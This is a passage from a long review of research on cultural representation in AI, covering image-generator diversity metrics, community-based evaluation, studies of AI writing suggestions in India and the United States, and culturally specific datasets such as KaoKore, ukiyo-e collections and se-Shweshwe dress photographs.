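For *GeoDiv*, Basu and colleagues generated 160,000 images of ten everyday things, such as houses and cars, in 16 countries. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, rated how wealthy each scene looked on a scale of 1 to 5. India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The model's ratings correlated well with those of people from the countries shown (0.76, where 1 means identical rankings). However, the team couldn't find raters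 for Nigeria, one of the three countries rated poorest.

*GeoDiv* also measures variety. The vision-language model answers questions such as "What is the house made of?" for every image, and the answers give an effective number of types:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of images with answer i. If half the houses are stone and half are brick, the effective number is 2. If 99% are stone and the rest are brick, it is about 1.06. Basu and colleagues then rescale the number so that 0 means every image has the same answer and 1 means all possible answers are equally common. In images from one version of Stable Diffusion, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone. Across all the models, 77% of the images of cars in Nigeria showed dirt or gravel roads, while 85% of the images of cars in the United States showed paved roads.

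This result quantifies the Peshawar complaint. FLUX.1, a newer model, mostly avoided the poverty stereotype by making nearly everything look polished. Its images varied very little in how well kept things were, which a few images could not have revealed. Whether this is progress depends on what people want, which *GeoDiv* does not study.

### Scores or conversations

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* that automatic scores alone can't capture cultural representation. They borrow the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thick description of a wink includes what the person meant by it, while a thin one includes only the fact that they closed one eye.

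Thirty-seven people from Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India wrote their own prompts and judged the resulting images alone, then took part in four-hour workshops. Participants cared about accuracy, for example whether a model drew Colombo's Lotus Tower correctly. They also noticed when something was missing, like beaches in images of Sri Lanka, which is an island, and when details weren't specific enough, such as a sari that looked northern rather than Marathi. They questioned whether scenes made social sense, as when women wore jewellery to a protest outside a press club. Participants also considered what an image implied. One Pakistani participant complained that every man had a beard, which he linked to Western stereotypes.

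Participants often couldn't explain their objections and said only that an image had a "vibe", so their judgement is hard to turn into a checklist. *Back to the Communities* began as a plan for a benchmark, but its researchers dropped the plan after experts in cultural studies warned them against a universal test.

Discussion didn't always lead to agreement. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant defended pictures of women in traditional clothes, saying that a model should represent the culture and not a small minority of women. Another replied that one image in four could show a woman from "a modern society". They also disagreed about whether cities should look "very clean". One, who wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in, argued that ambassadors would want a whitewashed Pakistan.

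A similar argument arose in the workshops for *Back to the Communities* over Gemini's images of children using technology. When the prompt named no place, Gemini showed the children in what looked like a museum. It showed African children in orderly groups, often at school. A participant from Lebanon thought this "mirrors" existing realities, and one from South Africa said the picture of a Congolese village reflected daily life in rural Africa. A British participant found the African children "regimented", like the pictures aid organisations have long used. All three could be right, since an accurate picture can still repeat a demeaning pattern.

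The case for automatic scores is mostly practical. Companies replace their models every few months, and nobody can hold a four-hour workshop for each version in every culture. Human evaluation can also require support for participants. Rastogi and colleagues paid for a counsellor at the university in Punjab because students might see disturbing images, and about 39% of the students there used the service.

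The two sides partly agree. Qadri and colleagues accept that thin measures have a place, and Basu and colleagues concede that cultural aspects of diversity are hard to measure at scale. Several of the problems described in the workshops are also easy to measure once someone has raised them. A program can calculate what share of the Pakistani men in a set of images have beards, or whether one woman in four wears Western clothes. But it can't determine in advance that beards matter, or what the right share would be.

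### Training a scorer on one community's ratings

Some researchers have tried to automate the community's judgement. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) tested whether an AI model could apply a rubric based on community knowledge, and reported several limitations of such judges. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) used ratings from community leaders instead of written rules. The researchers worked with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Each organisation collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear. Blind people in Kenya wanted to see correct braille equipment, as well as blind students in classrooms and careers. A leader from each organisation then rated up to 300 generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained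 a model to predict the ratings.

They tested it on new images that the same leaders had rated. In the table, 1 means a score ranks images exactly as the leader did, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Automatic score | Kenya, visual impairment | Kenya, short stature | United States, short stature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| General AI model rating how well image and prompt match | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
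| Model trained on the leader's ratings | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

CLIP scores were nearly useless here. The trained model did best in all three communities, but its lead over the general model wasn't statistically significant. Used as a filter, the trained model let through between 20% and 50% of the badly rated images, down from at least 95%, and kept most of the well-rated ones.

Nobody has yet shown that a scorer trained on one person's ratings works for a national culture, where that person would have to speak for millions. The organisations chose their leaders and had discussed what they wanted before the rating began. The two Pakistani participants who argued about women's clothes had no such agreement, so a scorer trained on either one's ratings would go against the other's view. The scorer would also rate each picture separately, so even if it were trained on the ratings of the participant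 who wanted one woman in four to look modern, it could give high scores to four pictures of women in traditional dress.

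## AI writing suggestions tested in India and the United States

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested how AI suggestions change people's own writing when the assistant has no information about which country they live in. The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept only those who had lived in one country all their lives.

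### The experiment

Every participant wrote four short pieces in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival. The researchers included the fourth, an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, to bring out less visible cultural values.

The study randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to get suggestions from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest language model. When a writer paused for a tenth of a second, up to ten suggested words appeared in grey after the cursor, and the writer could press Tab to accept them. The prompt gave GPT-4o the topic but not the writer's country. Its first suggestion to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi when the topic was food, and Christmas when the topic was festivals.

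| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per piece, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per piece, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a program guessing the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

AI suggestions saved Indians 99 seconds per piece and Americans 71, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. The effect on time was large for Indians (a Cliff's delta of 0.5) and medium for Americans (0.33). This means that a randomly chosen text written without AI took longer than one written with it about three times in four for Indians and about two times in three for Americans.

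The paper nevertheless reports greater efficiency gains for Americans, based on writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw and Americans 19%, so the Indian figure could be lower even if both groups wrote at the same speed. Indians did at least as well on total time, which is what a user would notice.

### Measuring similarity

To compare texts, the researchers used another OpenAI model to turn each one into a vector of 3,072 numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of texts on the same topic:

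cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Texts also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States.

Text length can distort this kind of score. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined a reported rise in similarity among conservative Reddit users. When they replaced each comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained, so the score had mostly reflected length. However, the Indian and American texts were all of similar length, and Liu and Shu's survey of 31 studies rated none of the one-off comparisons using this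 type of vector as at risk.

The significance tests are a bigger problem because they treat 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations, although the pairs come from only 118 people. The evidence is therefore weaker than the very small p-values suggest.

To test which group's writing moved toward the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted Indian texts with unassisted American ones, and AI-assisted American texts with unassisted Indian ones. Relative to texts written without any AI, similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had suggestions and by 0.12 when only the Americans did. This is consistent with a shift toward American writing, but GPT-4o also supplied a larger share of the Indians' text (53%) than of the Americans' (42%), which may explain some of the gap.

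### What people wrote and how they wrote it

The suggestions might have changed people's choice of subject, their style, or both. The evidence on subjects is limited. None of the 24 Indians writing without AI chose sushi as a favourite food, while three of the 36 writing with AI did. Christmas was the favourite festival of three Indians without AI and five with it, almost the same share.

The paper reports that 54% of Indians chose an Indian public figure without AI and 44% with it, but the second number is wrong. The list of choices in the appendix shows that 23 of the 36 Indians with AI, or 64%, chose an Indian figure. The 44% seems to come from counting the 16 different names instead of the 23 people who chose them. The paper opens with a cartoon of a user who wants to write about the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan and settles for Sylvester Stallone. Two Indians with AI did write about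 Stallone, but nobody knows whom they would have chosen without AI.

The evidence on style is better. The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country from a text's vector of 3,072 numbers, and it was less accurate on AI-assisted texts. To check that the classifier wasn't just missing the names of Indian dishes and festivals, they repeated the test with small random subsets of the numbers, and the drop in accuracy remained. This check is weak because these vectors tend to spread information about a text's subject across many numbers, so a random subset may still distinguish a text about biryani from one about pizza.

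The emails are a stronger test because they contain no favourite dishes or celebrities. With AI suggestions, the classifier's accuracy on them fell to 60%, compared with the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian". The most common suggestions for this task included stock phrases such as "finds you well". If both groups accept the same stock phrases, their emails become hard to tell apart even if the Indian emails haven't become more American in style.

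Without AI, Indians repeated words more than Americans did. With AI, Indians repeated words less and matched the Americans, whose level of repetition didn't change. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since errors flagged by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both countries.

AI suggestions can steer a writer without changing the subject. In one essay, an Indian participant typed "My favorite festival is Di", and GPT-4o completed "Diwali" and added "because of". The question had asked how people celebrate, but the sentence now needed a reason, and the reason given was lights and sweets. The essay went on to family gatherings, new clothes and gifts. Another participant, writing about Diwali without AI, described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Because GPT-4o suggested the right festival, counting mentions of Indian festivals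 would not have revealed the change.

These were two different people, though, and the first might never have mentioned Lakshmi anyway. Other examples in the paper count against its argument. An AI-assisted essay on Pongal, a South Indian harvest festival, names the sun god, the three days and the patterns people draw on the ground, and is at least as specific as the unassisted one. The researchers argue that words like "rich" and "aromatic" exoticise biryani, but the participant who described it without AI called nutmeg "exotic". The case for representational harm rests on the researchers' own reading of the essays, as they report no ratings from Indian readers.

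### The interface and the use of English

The experiment used only one model, so it measures the effect of the suggestions, not of the training data. Training mostly on Western web text could explain why GPT-4o suggested pizza and Christmas, but so could the timing of the suggestions. They appeared before the writer had typed anything specific to India, and in an informal check, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text provided some context. The same model might therefore have suggested pizza less often if the interface had waited for a full sentence.

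In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment with 149 Indians and Americans, again using GPT-4o. Indians again relied on it more: AI supplied 44% of their text, compared with 18% of the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues had also reported that Indians modified suggestions significantly more often, but the new study did not find this. The earlier finding came from resampling the same data 100 times and treating the results as new observations, which can make a small difference look certain.

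Some participants first saw a bar chart of GPT-4o's answers to survey questions about values, such as the importance of family and religion. AI text made up 24% of their essays, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart, and their essays were less alike (0.46 against 0.53). Both groups used the same model, so its influence depends partly on how a product presents it. However, two other groups answered the survey themselves before seeing the chart, and their essays were no less alike than those of the group without a chart. Every group had AI suggestions, so the study can't confirm that suggestions make writing more uniform.

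Most participants who wrote emails asking for leave gave vague reasons such as a "family emergency", and only 16% gave specific ones. If AI suggestions replace a cousin's wedding with "personal matters", the email loses cultural content as well as style.

Writing in English is another possible cause, since it was probably a second language for most of the Indian participants. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues removed this difference in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) by having 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write in their own languages. Each employee wrote three emails to a boss, one without AI, one with a direct AI draft, and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft of the kind associated with Japan. The drafts came from newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The researchers counted polite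 and indirect phrases per 100 words.

The Japanese count fell by 3.70 phrases with the direct draft, and the American count rose by 4.90 with the indirect draft. Drafts in a group's usual style changed its count by about half a phrase or less. These results follow almost automatically from the setup, because on average more than 85% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, and the researchers had deliberately picked the drafts that differed most. The analysis included only people who asked for both drafts, which left out about a third of the Americans.

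Still, the experiment shows that the effect requires neither a second language nor a Western style. People keep most of what a tool suggests, and an American with a Japanese-style tool will send Japanese-style emails. However, the language of the prompt does affect what the tool suggests. The same models used 10.5 polite and indirect phrases per 100 words when prompted in Japanese and 7.8 when prompted in English. Some of what looks like a model's Western character may therefore come from using it in English. The Indian experiment could not test this because it had no Hindi or Tamil version.

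### A model trained on Indian languages

The best way to test the effect of training data is to change only the data. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by using Sarvam-M, an Indian model made by further training a general model from Mistral on Hindi and nine other Indian languages. In the study, 115 Indians wrote about food, festivals and public figures and drafted the same kind of email. 24 wrote without AI, 36 used GPT-4o, 29 used Sarvam-M, and 26 used Sarvam-M with an instruction to respond as an average person in India.

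Sarvam-M's suggestions preserved Indian style no better than GPT-4o's, and the extra instruction didn't help. The first two groups of essays are the same size as in the original experiment and may be reused from it, so this may not be an independent replication of the GPT-4o result.

Sarvam-M's extra training doesn't seem to have taught it much about India, so it is too soon to conclude that cultural data doesn't matter. On 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs, it scored 79%, slightly below the 81% of the Mistral model it came from. Text in Hindi isn't necessarily about Indian life, and the researchers blame a shortage of culturally grounded text, especially for the first and largest stage of training.

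Instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly, could also be responsible. In the same study, researchers asked models whether military rule would be a good way to govern a country. In surveys, 53% of Indians called it good, while 63% of Americans called it very bad. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad". A model that had only absorbed American opinion would presumably have put closer to 63% there, so tuning toward one acceptable answer seems a more likely cause. This is a guess, because all 12 models in the study had been instruction-tuned, and none of these writing experiments compares a model before and after tuning.

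### Stories for 236 countries

Autocomplete tools continue text that a person has started. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) instead examines what a model writes with almost no guidance. In January 2025, Rettberg and Wigers sent GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" and collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries, or 11,800 in all.

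Most of the stories Rettberg and Wigers read had the same plot. The main character lives in a small town or village, or returns to one from the city, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and brings them together, often with a festival. The stories are a good example of cultural flattening because they add local details to this shared plot. Norwegian stories have fjords and forest spirits, and Palestinian ones have olive trees. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the 50 American titles begin with "The Last Train". Rettberg and Wigers point out that Norway's best-known folktales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never considers going back.

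The stories' titles are clearly alike, but it is less certain that their plots are. Rettberg and Wigers closely read the stories for Norway, the United States, Israel and Palestine, and sampled many others, but they don't report how many of the 11,800 follow the pattern. Some heroes in the Indian stories leave their village to get an education, although many return.

The plot does look American. A *New York Times* analysis that Rettberg and Wigers cite found that in 40% of 424 Hallmark films, a brand of American television romance, the heroine returns to her small hometown. But the American stories are as formulaic as the others, so the model's better knowledge of the West doesn't fully explain the pattern. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that safety measures also play a part. Developers filter violent text out of the training data and then tune models to avoid harmful output, which could explain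 why a story about Israelis and Palestinians ends in a community art project. They also ask whether their own prompt caused some of the similarity. They had added the word "potential" to stop the model from summarising existing novels, and when they left it out, the stories usually came in each country's own language instead of English.

Nobody seems to have tested whether training a model on a culture's own literature would change the stories it writes. The Sarvam-M study comes closest, but its participants wrote emails and short essays about their own lives, not fiction. Researchers could test this directly by training a model on Tamil novels, for example, and asking Tamil readers to compare its stories from before and after the training.

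## KaoKore: faces from pre-modern Japanese painting

Researchers in Japan have spent more than a decade turning some of the millions of old books and pictures in the country's libraries and universities into training data. One result is KaoKore, a set of faces from picture scrolls and books of the 16th and 17th centuries. Public and university collections supplied the artworks and art historians labelled the faces, so it is about as carefully sourced as a culturally specific dataset can be. Its makers did not test whether it reduces representational harm.

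### Books that few people can read

For over a thousand years, people in Japan wrote in a cursive script called kuzushiji. *Survey on Deep Learning-based Kuzushiji Recognition* (Ueki and Kojima, 2020) reports that schools stopped teaching it around 1900 and that only a few thousand people can still read it. A national catalogue lists over 1.7 million books from before 1867. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018) estimates that another 3 million books and a billion documents survive outside the catalogue.

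In 2014, the National Institute of Japanese Literature and other institutes began to digitise about 300,000 old books and transcribe some of them. Transcription produced a box around each character. Literature scholars didn't think the boxes were worth sharing, but the Center for Open Data in the Humanities in Tokyo saw that pictures of characters paired with their transcriptions could be used to train a recognition model. By 2018, the resulting dataset contained 403,242 characters.

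Clanuwat and colleagues turned part of the Kuzushiji dataset into Kuzushiji-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. They argue that machine-learning researchers mostly don't care what a benchmark's images show, so they might as well practise on classical Japanese. To match MNIST's ten classes, Kuzushiji-MNIST includes only ten of the 49 needed for hiragana, the main phonetic script. The best model identified 98.83% of its characters, compared with 99.54% of MNIST's digits. The test characters came from the same 35 books as the training characters, so these scores don't show how well a model would read a new book.

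The paper also includes a generative experiment that redraws old kanji (Chinese-derived characters) in modern form. One network compresses a picture of the old character into 64 numbers, a second predicts the 64 numbers for its modern equivalent, and a third draws that character stroke by stroke. Clanuwat and colleagues show examples, some of which are wrong, but report no score.

Tarin Clanuwat later created miwo, an app that converts kuzushiji into modern Japanese. People have downloaded it more than 200,000 times, according to *Sharing Traditional Edo Culture Through AI*, an interview in the Tokyo government's Tokyo Updates. The app is probably the clearest public benefit of this line of work, but it concerns access to old books rather than how people are depicted.

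### From scrolls to 5,552 faces

The Center for Open Data in the Humanities did something similar with pictures when it released the Collection of Facial Expressions in 2018. The collection consists of faces cropped from artworks that the National Institute of Japanese Literature, Kyoto University and Keio University had put online, with labels added by specialists. It was meant to help art historians study style, for instance by comparing how different painters drew a nose.

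For *KaoKore* (2020), Yingtao Tian and five colleagues, including Clanuwat, converted the collection into 5,552 colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each image is labelled by gender (male or female) and social status: noble, warrior, commoner or "incarnation", which covers non-human figures such as gods in human form. The team dropped labels that were too rare, such as priesthood. That makes sense for a benchmark, but a classifier trained on KaoKore can't identify monks.

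Nobody alive belongs to the Japan of 1600, so art historians are the closest this dataset could come to having cultural insiders. The holding institutions also keep some oversight. The project's download page, the Center for Open Data in the Humanities' *KaoKore Dataset*, provides a program that fetches the images, rather than the images themselves, so that the institutions can check which ones people use. The page also asks users not to repackage the images, but this seems to be more a courtesy than a rule, because the dataset's licence allows copying and adaptation with credit. The dataset has since grown to 9,683 images.

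### Nobles, warriors and "data bias"

Tian's team trained seven standard classifiers on the 5,552 faces. Inception-v3 did best on gender, with 96.58% accuracy. Status was harder to classify. ResNet-34 reached 84.82% and Inception-v3 84.25%, while the weakest model, VGG-11, reached 78.74%.

These averages hide differences between the statuses, because nobles and warriors greatly outnumber commoners and incarnations. *Tackling Data Bias in Painting Classification with Style Transfer* (Vijendran, Li and Shum, 2023) reports both overall accuracy and recall, the share of each status that a model identifies correctly. The best model had an accuracy of 83.22% but an average recall of 73.86%, which suggests that it did worse on the rarer statuses.

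To reach even that level, they made extra training pictures by repainting one face in the colours and textures of another face of the same status. Without these pictures, the same model had 78.43% accuracy and 69.55% recall. Some of the repainted faces had green smears because many figures in KaoKore wear green or stand in front of a green background.

The "data bias" in the title means unequal numbers of examples per class. A follow-up, *ST-SACLF* (2024), uses "bias-aware" in the same sense to describe its classifier. Neither paper is about how Japanese people are depicted. Training on the repainted images teaches the classifier to ignore style, which the art historians had collected the faces to study. KaoKore seems to have become useful to these researchers mainly because it is small, unevenly distributed across classes, and difficult.

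The best status accuracy that Vijendran and colleagues list is 89.04%, from a 2021 method. Progress since 2020 is hard to judge from their table because their own experiments used 8,446 images, while the seven original results came from the first version of the dataset, which had 5,552 images.

### Generated faces and brushstrokes

For the generative experiments, Tian's team first trained StyleGAN, a GAN that Nvidia researchers had designed to produce realistic photographs of faces. It generated new faces in the style of the scrolls. The other two methods redraw an existing face with brushstrokes. In one, called Learning to Paint, a program learns by trial and error where to put each stroke and what colour to make it. In the other, intrinsic style transfer, a program adjusts the strokes until an image-recognition network responds to the new picture much as it does to the original. Both methods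 work only from the finished picture, so there is no reason to think their strokes follow the painter's order.

The team judged all three by eye. This is less careless than it sounds, because the usual score, FID, works badly on small art collections. Its formula is:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values of 2,048 visual features in the real and generated images, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together. Each Σ contains about 2.1 million different numbers, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand faces, and the errors inflate the distance. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), which introduced a set of 1,336 faces from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, concluded that FID is "not an ideal metric for small datasets" and also reported KID. In addition, the network that extracts the features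 was trained on photographs, and *Evaluation of Illustration Generators with Domain-Specific Representations* warns that such scores may give incorrect results for drawings.

Human judges could have filled the gap, but Tian's team reported no ratings from art historians or the Japanese public. A later project on Chinese woodblock prints, *Innovating China's Intangible Cultural Heritage with DeepSeek + MidJourney* (2025), used both FID and a questionnaire about the authenticity and artistic quality of its images. Authenticity is closer than FID to what a community might care about. The project gave the image generator Midjourney traditional prints from Yangliuqing as references, so it didn't need to train a model on a new dataset.

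*KaoKore* claims value for art history, machine learning and the preservation of heritage. It doesn't claim to reduce harm, and its experiments couldn't have shown that. A StyleGAN trained only on KaoKore will draw pre-modern Japanese faces, but this doesn't show what Stable Diffusion draws for "a person in Kyoto". To test whether the dataset reduces harm, someone would have to add the faces to a general-purpose model's training data and ask Japanese viewers to compare its images from before and after.

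A developer who added thousands of 16th-century nobles and warriors to a training set, all captioned "Japanese", might well make the model worse. It could show present-day Japanese people in historical dress, much like the Egyptian air passengers in pharaohs' headcloths. Captions that gave the century and the type of artwork would reduce this risk, and the institutions already have that information.

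### Ukiyo-e and a face detector made for photographs

Ukiyo-e, a popular art of the Edo period (1603–1868), includes paintings and mass-produced woodblock prints of actors, fashionable women, landscapes and daily life. In *Ukiyo-e Analysis and Creativity with Attribute and Geometry Annotation* (2021), Tian, Clanuwat and colleagues built a much larger dataset from these works. They started with 11,103 works that Ritsumeikan University's Art Research Center in Kyoto had digitised, and for which experts had compiled the artists and dates. They extracted 18,921 faces and added 5,000 from an existing collection.

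This time, Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service designed for photographs, did most of the labelling. It found the faces and marked points such as the corners of the eyes. To check its accuracy, experts marked the same points by hand on 69 works. Rekognition was off by about 10 pixels on average for one corner of the mouth, but by 53 for the top of one eyebrow. Most ukiyo-e faces are turned to one side, which hides part of the jaw, and Rekognition placed points there anyway. Tian and colleagues discarded the unreliable points and calculated 252 angles between the others for each face. Faces that Rekognition missed altogether never entered the dataset, and the check couldn't measure how many there were.

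When the team plotted the faces by these angles, two artists stood apart. One was Hirosada, who worked in Osaka while most of the others worked in Edo, now Tokyo. Faces from KaoKore also formed a separate group from ukiyo-e faces, which overlapped only slightly with photographs of real people. The team judged this from the plots, and detection errors may explain some of the separation, but the results suggest that even "Japanese art" is too broad a category for a dataset. KaoKore would be a poor guide to prints from the 1850s and an even poorer guide to Japanese people today.

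Tian and colleagues also trained a model to colour line drawings in the style of a chosen print, and again showed examples but no viewers' ratings. They point out that colours in prints of kabuki theatre are partly tied to the characters, so changing them can change a scene's meaning. They see this as a subject for scholars to explore, but it also means a picture can look convincing and still be wrong in ways only a specialist would notice.

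Later datasets relied less on expert labelling. *Stylistic Multi-Task Analysis of Ukiyo-e Woodblock Prints* (2024) collected more than 175,000 images from the website ukiyo-e.org, about 16 times as many works as the 2021 dataset, although a few artists account for a large share. *Context-Infused Visual Grounding for Art* (2024) used one AI model to clean up the descriptions of some of these prints and another to mark where each described person appears. The researchers corrected the labels by hand only for the 1,100 test images, about a tenth of the total, so the accuracy of the training labels depends on the two models.

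The 2021 dataset has found at least one use in art history. *Disruptive Transformation of Artworks in Master-Disciple Relationships* (2025) used it to compare the styles of masters and their pupils.

### Evo-Ukiyoe

In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI, where Clanuwat now works, released Evo-Ukiyoe, which generates ukiyo-e-style images from Japanese prompts. McKay reports in *Sakana AI Launches New Models for Ukiyo-e Art Generation and Colorization* that Sakana trained it on 24,038 prints supplied by Ritsumeikan University. Sakana built it from a Japanese-language model that the company had made by merging existing image generators, including Stability AI's SDXL.

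Sakana fine-tuned this model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. If a layer is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, LoRA can represent the correction as the product of a 1,000-by-8 table and an 8-by-1,000 table, so training sets 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This makes it practical to specialise a large model with a collection the size of a museum's, but the model still relies on what it learned from its original data.

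The results are best for things that ukiyo-e artists often drew, such as cherry blossoms, kimono and birds. According to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI drops image models to generate Japan's traditional ukiyo-e artwork*, Sakana says that prompts for a hamburger or a laptop sometimes produce images that don't look like ukiyo-e at all. A bias toward kimono is hardly a fault in a tool for making ukiyo-e, but it would be exoticism in a general-purpose generator. Japanese Stable Diffusion, an earlier attempt to adapt such a generator to Japan, is more relevant to that problem.

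*Evo-Ukiyoe-v1*, the model's documentation by Clanuwat, Shing and colleagues, describes the model as experimental and intended for educational purposes. It reports no evaluation, not even an FID. Ryo Akama, who directs the Ritsumeikan centre, hopes the model will inspire artists and lead enthusiasts back to the original prints. Researchers could easily study this, for example by comparing visits to the university's online collection before and after the release.

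A companion model, Evo-Nishikie, adds colour to book illustrations printed in a single ink. Sakana AI's *Evo-Nishikie-v1* demonstrates it on pages from the National Institute of Japanese Literature, the source of many of the books used to make Kuzushiji-MNIST. The added colours are guesses, and a reader who didn't know this could mistake them for historical evidence.

Clanuwat has also trained a chatbot, Karamaru, on 2,500 Edo-period books to answer with the vocabulary and outlook of the time. This comes close to testing whether a culture's own literature changes what a model writes, but Tokyo Updates does not compare its answers with those of the same model before training.

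### What other cultures would need

Japan had several advantages that are hard to reproduce. The artworks survived, Japanese institutions held them, and their makers died so long ago that copyright was no obstacle. The government and universities had already paid for much of the scanning, and specialists could tell a noble from a warrior by the hair and clothes. Adding face labels should be fairly cheap for a country with a similar archive. A country without one would have to start by photographing the works or searching the web, as the makers of se-Shweshwe did.

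China, Iran and India look well placed to copy this approach, although foreign museums hold many Indian paintings and would have a say in their use. The approach suits cultures with a long tradition of painting people on paper much better than those whose main arts are weaving, carving or song. Textiles can still supply patterns. *Multimodal Conditioning of Fine-Tuned Stable Diffusion XL* (2026) fine-tuned a generator to produce motifs from ulos, the woven cloth of the Batak people of Sumatra. The paper compared 30, 40 and 50 generation steps and chose 30, partly because it gave the lowest average FID (253.67), although FID can't show whether a Batak weaver would accept the motif.

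Image generators could also take income from weavers and other living craftspeople, as one of Qadri and colleagues' participants feared for the makers of kalamkari. KaoKore could avoid this problem because the painters of its scrolls are long dead. For a living craft, a library's permission to use its scans wouldn't address the risk to the makers' income.

Old archives also do little to correct images of the present. Historical paintings might help a model depict Peshawar's frescoes, but it would need recent photographs to show the city's markets as they look today.

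## se-Shweshwe: dresses from Southern Africa

se-Shweshwe is a printed cotton that people across Southern Africa wear, especially at weddings and other ceremonies. Malobola, Rostamzadeh and Mohamed (2022), in *se-Shweshwe Inspired Fashion Generation*, trained a small image generator on photographs of clothes made from it. They had no expert-labelled archive like the one behind KaoKore, so they collected the photographs through a web search. They also wrote at length about whether a project like theirs is a form of cultural appropriation.

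### A cloth with several origins

The cloth's history begins with printed Indian cottons, which became fashionable in Europe from the 16th century. Traders later brought European-made prints to South Africa. In the 19th century a French missionary gave some to King Moshoeshoe of Lesotho, who made the cloth popular, and it is probably named after him. German and Swiss settlers wore it too, and one of its Xhosa names is *ujamani*. Da Gama Textiles has made the cloth in South Africa's Eastern Cape since 1982 and has bought the rights to Three Cats, the best-known brand.

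Se-Shweshwe cloth was originally indigo with small geometric patterns or flowers, but it now comes in many colours. Several peoples share the tradition of wearing it, though none of them invented the cloth. Newly married Xhosa women wear it, as do the Batswana and the Basotho, and Herero women in Namibia make dresses from it.

Malobola and colleagues wanted to help the small dressmakers who use shweshwe fabric. They report that 70% of South Africa's cultural fashion businesses are informal, with an average turnover of about R96,000 (roughly $6,400) a year. A designer usually draws a garment, sews a trial version in cheap cotton and then makes a sample in the real fabric. If a program could turn the drawing into a realistic picture, a customer could order the dress before anyone cut the cloth.

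### From 640 photographs to 500 pairs

The team searched Google Images for "se-Shweshwe dresses", "Batswana traditional dresses" and "Basotho traditional dress", and collected 640 photographs from social media, forums and blogs. They kept 500 after discarding duplicates, low-resolution pictures and irrelevant objects. They cropped these to 256 by 256 pixels and removed faces for privacy. Because models trained on pictures with busy backgrounds had produced poor images, they also erased the backgrounds with online tools and corrected mistakes by hand.

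None of the searches mentioned the Xhosa or the Herero. The first phrase may have returned pictures of their dresses, but the team didn't report how many pictures came from each people. Searching for dresses also leaves out most men's clothes, although South African designers use the cloth for both men's and women's clothing.

To learn to turn sketches into photographs, a model needs pairs that show the same dress. Hiring an artist to draw 500 dresses would have cost too much, so the team made the sketches from the photographs. Malobola (2022), in *Generating African Inspired Fashion Designs*, a master's dissertation on the same project, describes the method. A program turns the photograph grey, inverts it, blurs it and inverts it again, then divides the grey photograph by the result. The two inversions cancel out, so each pixel of the sketch is roughly:

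sketch = brightness of the pixel ÷ average brightness around it

In a plain dark blue sleeve, every pixel is about as bright as its neighbours, so the ratio is close to 1 and the program draws the sleeve as white. Next to a white dot on the same cloth, the blue pixels are darker than their surroundings, so the ratio falls below 1 and a grey line appears around the dot.

The sketches can therefore contain the outlines of the printed pattern as well as the shape of the dress. A dressmaker's quick drawing would show the neckline and hem but probably not hundreds of tiny dots, so it would give the model much less detail. Malobola lists tests on real sketches as future work.

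### Training Pix2pix on 400 pairs

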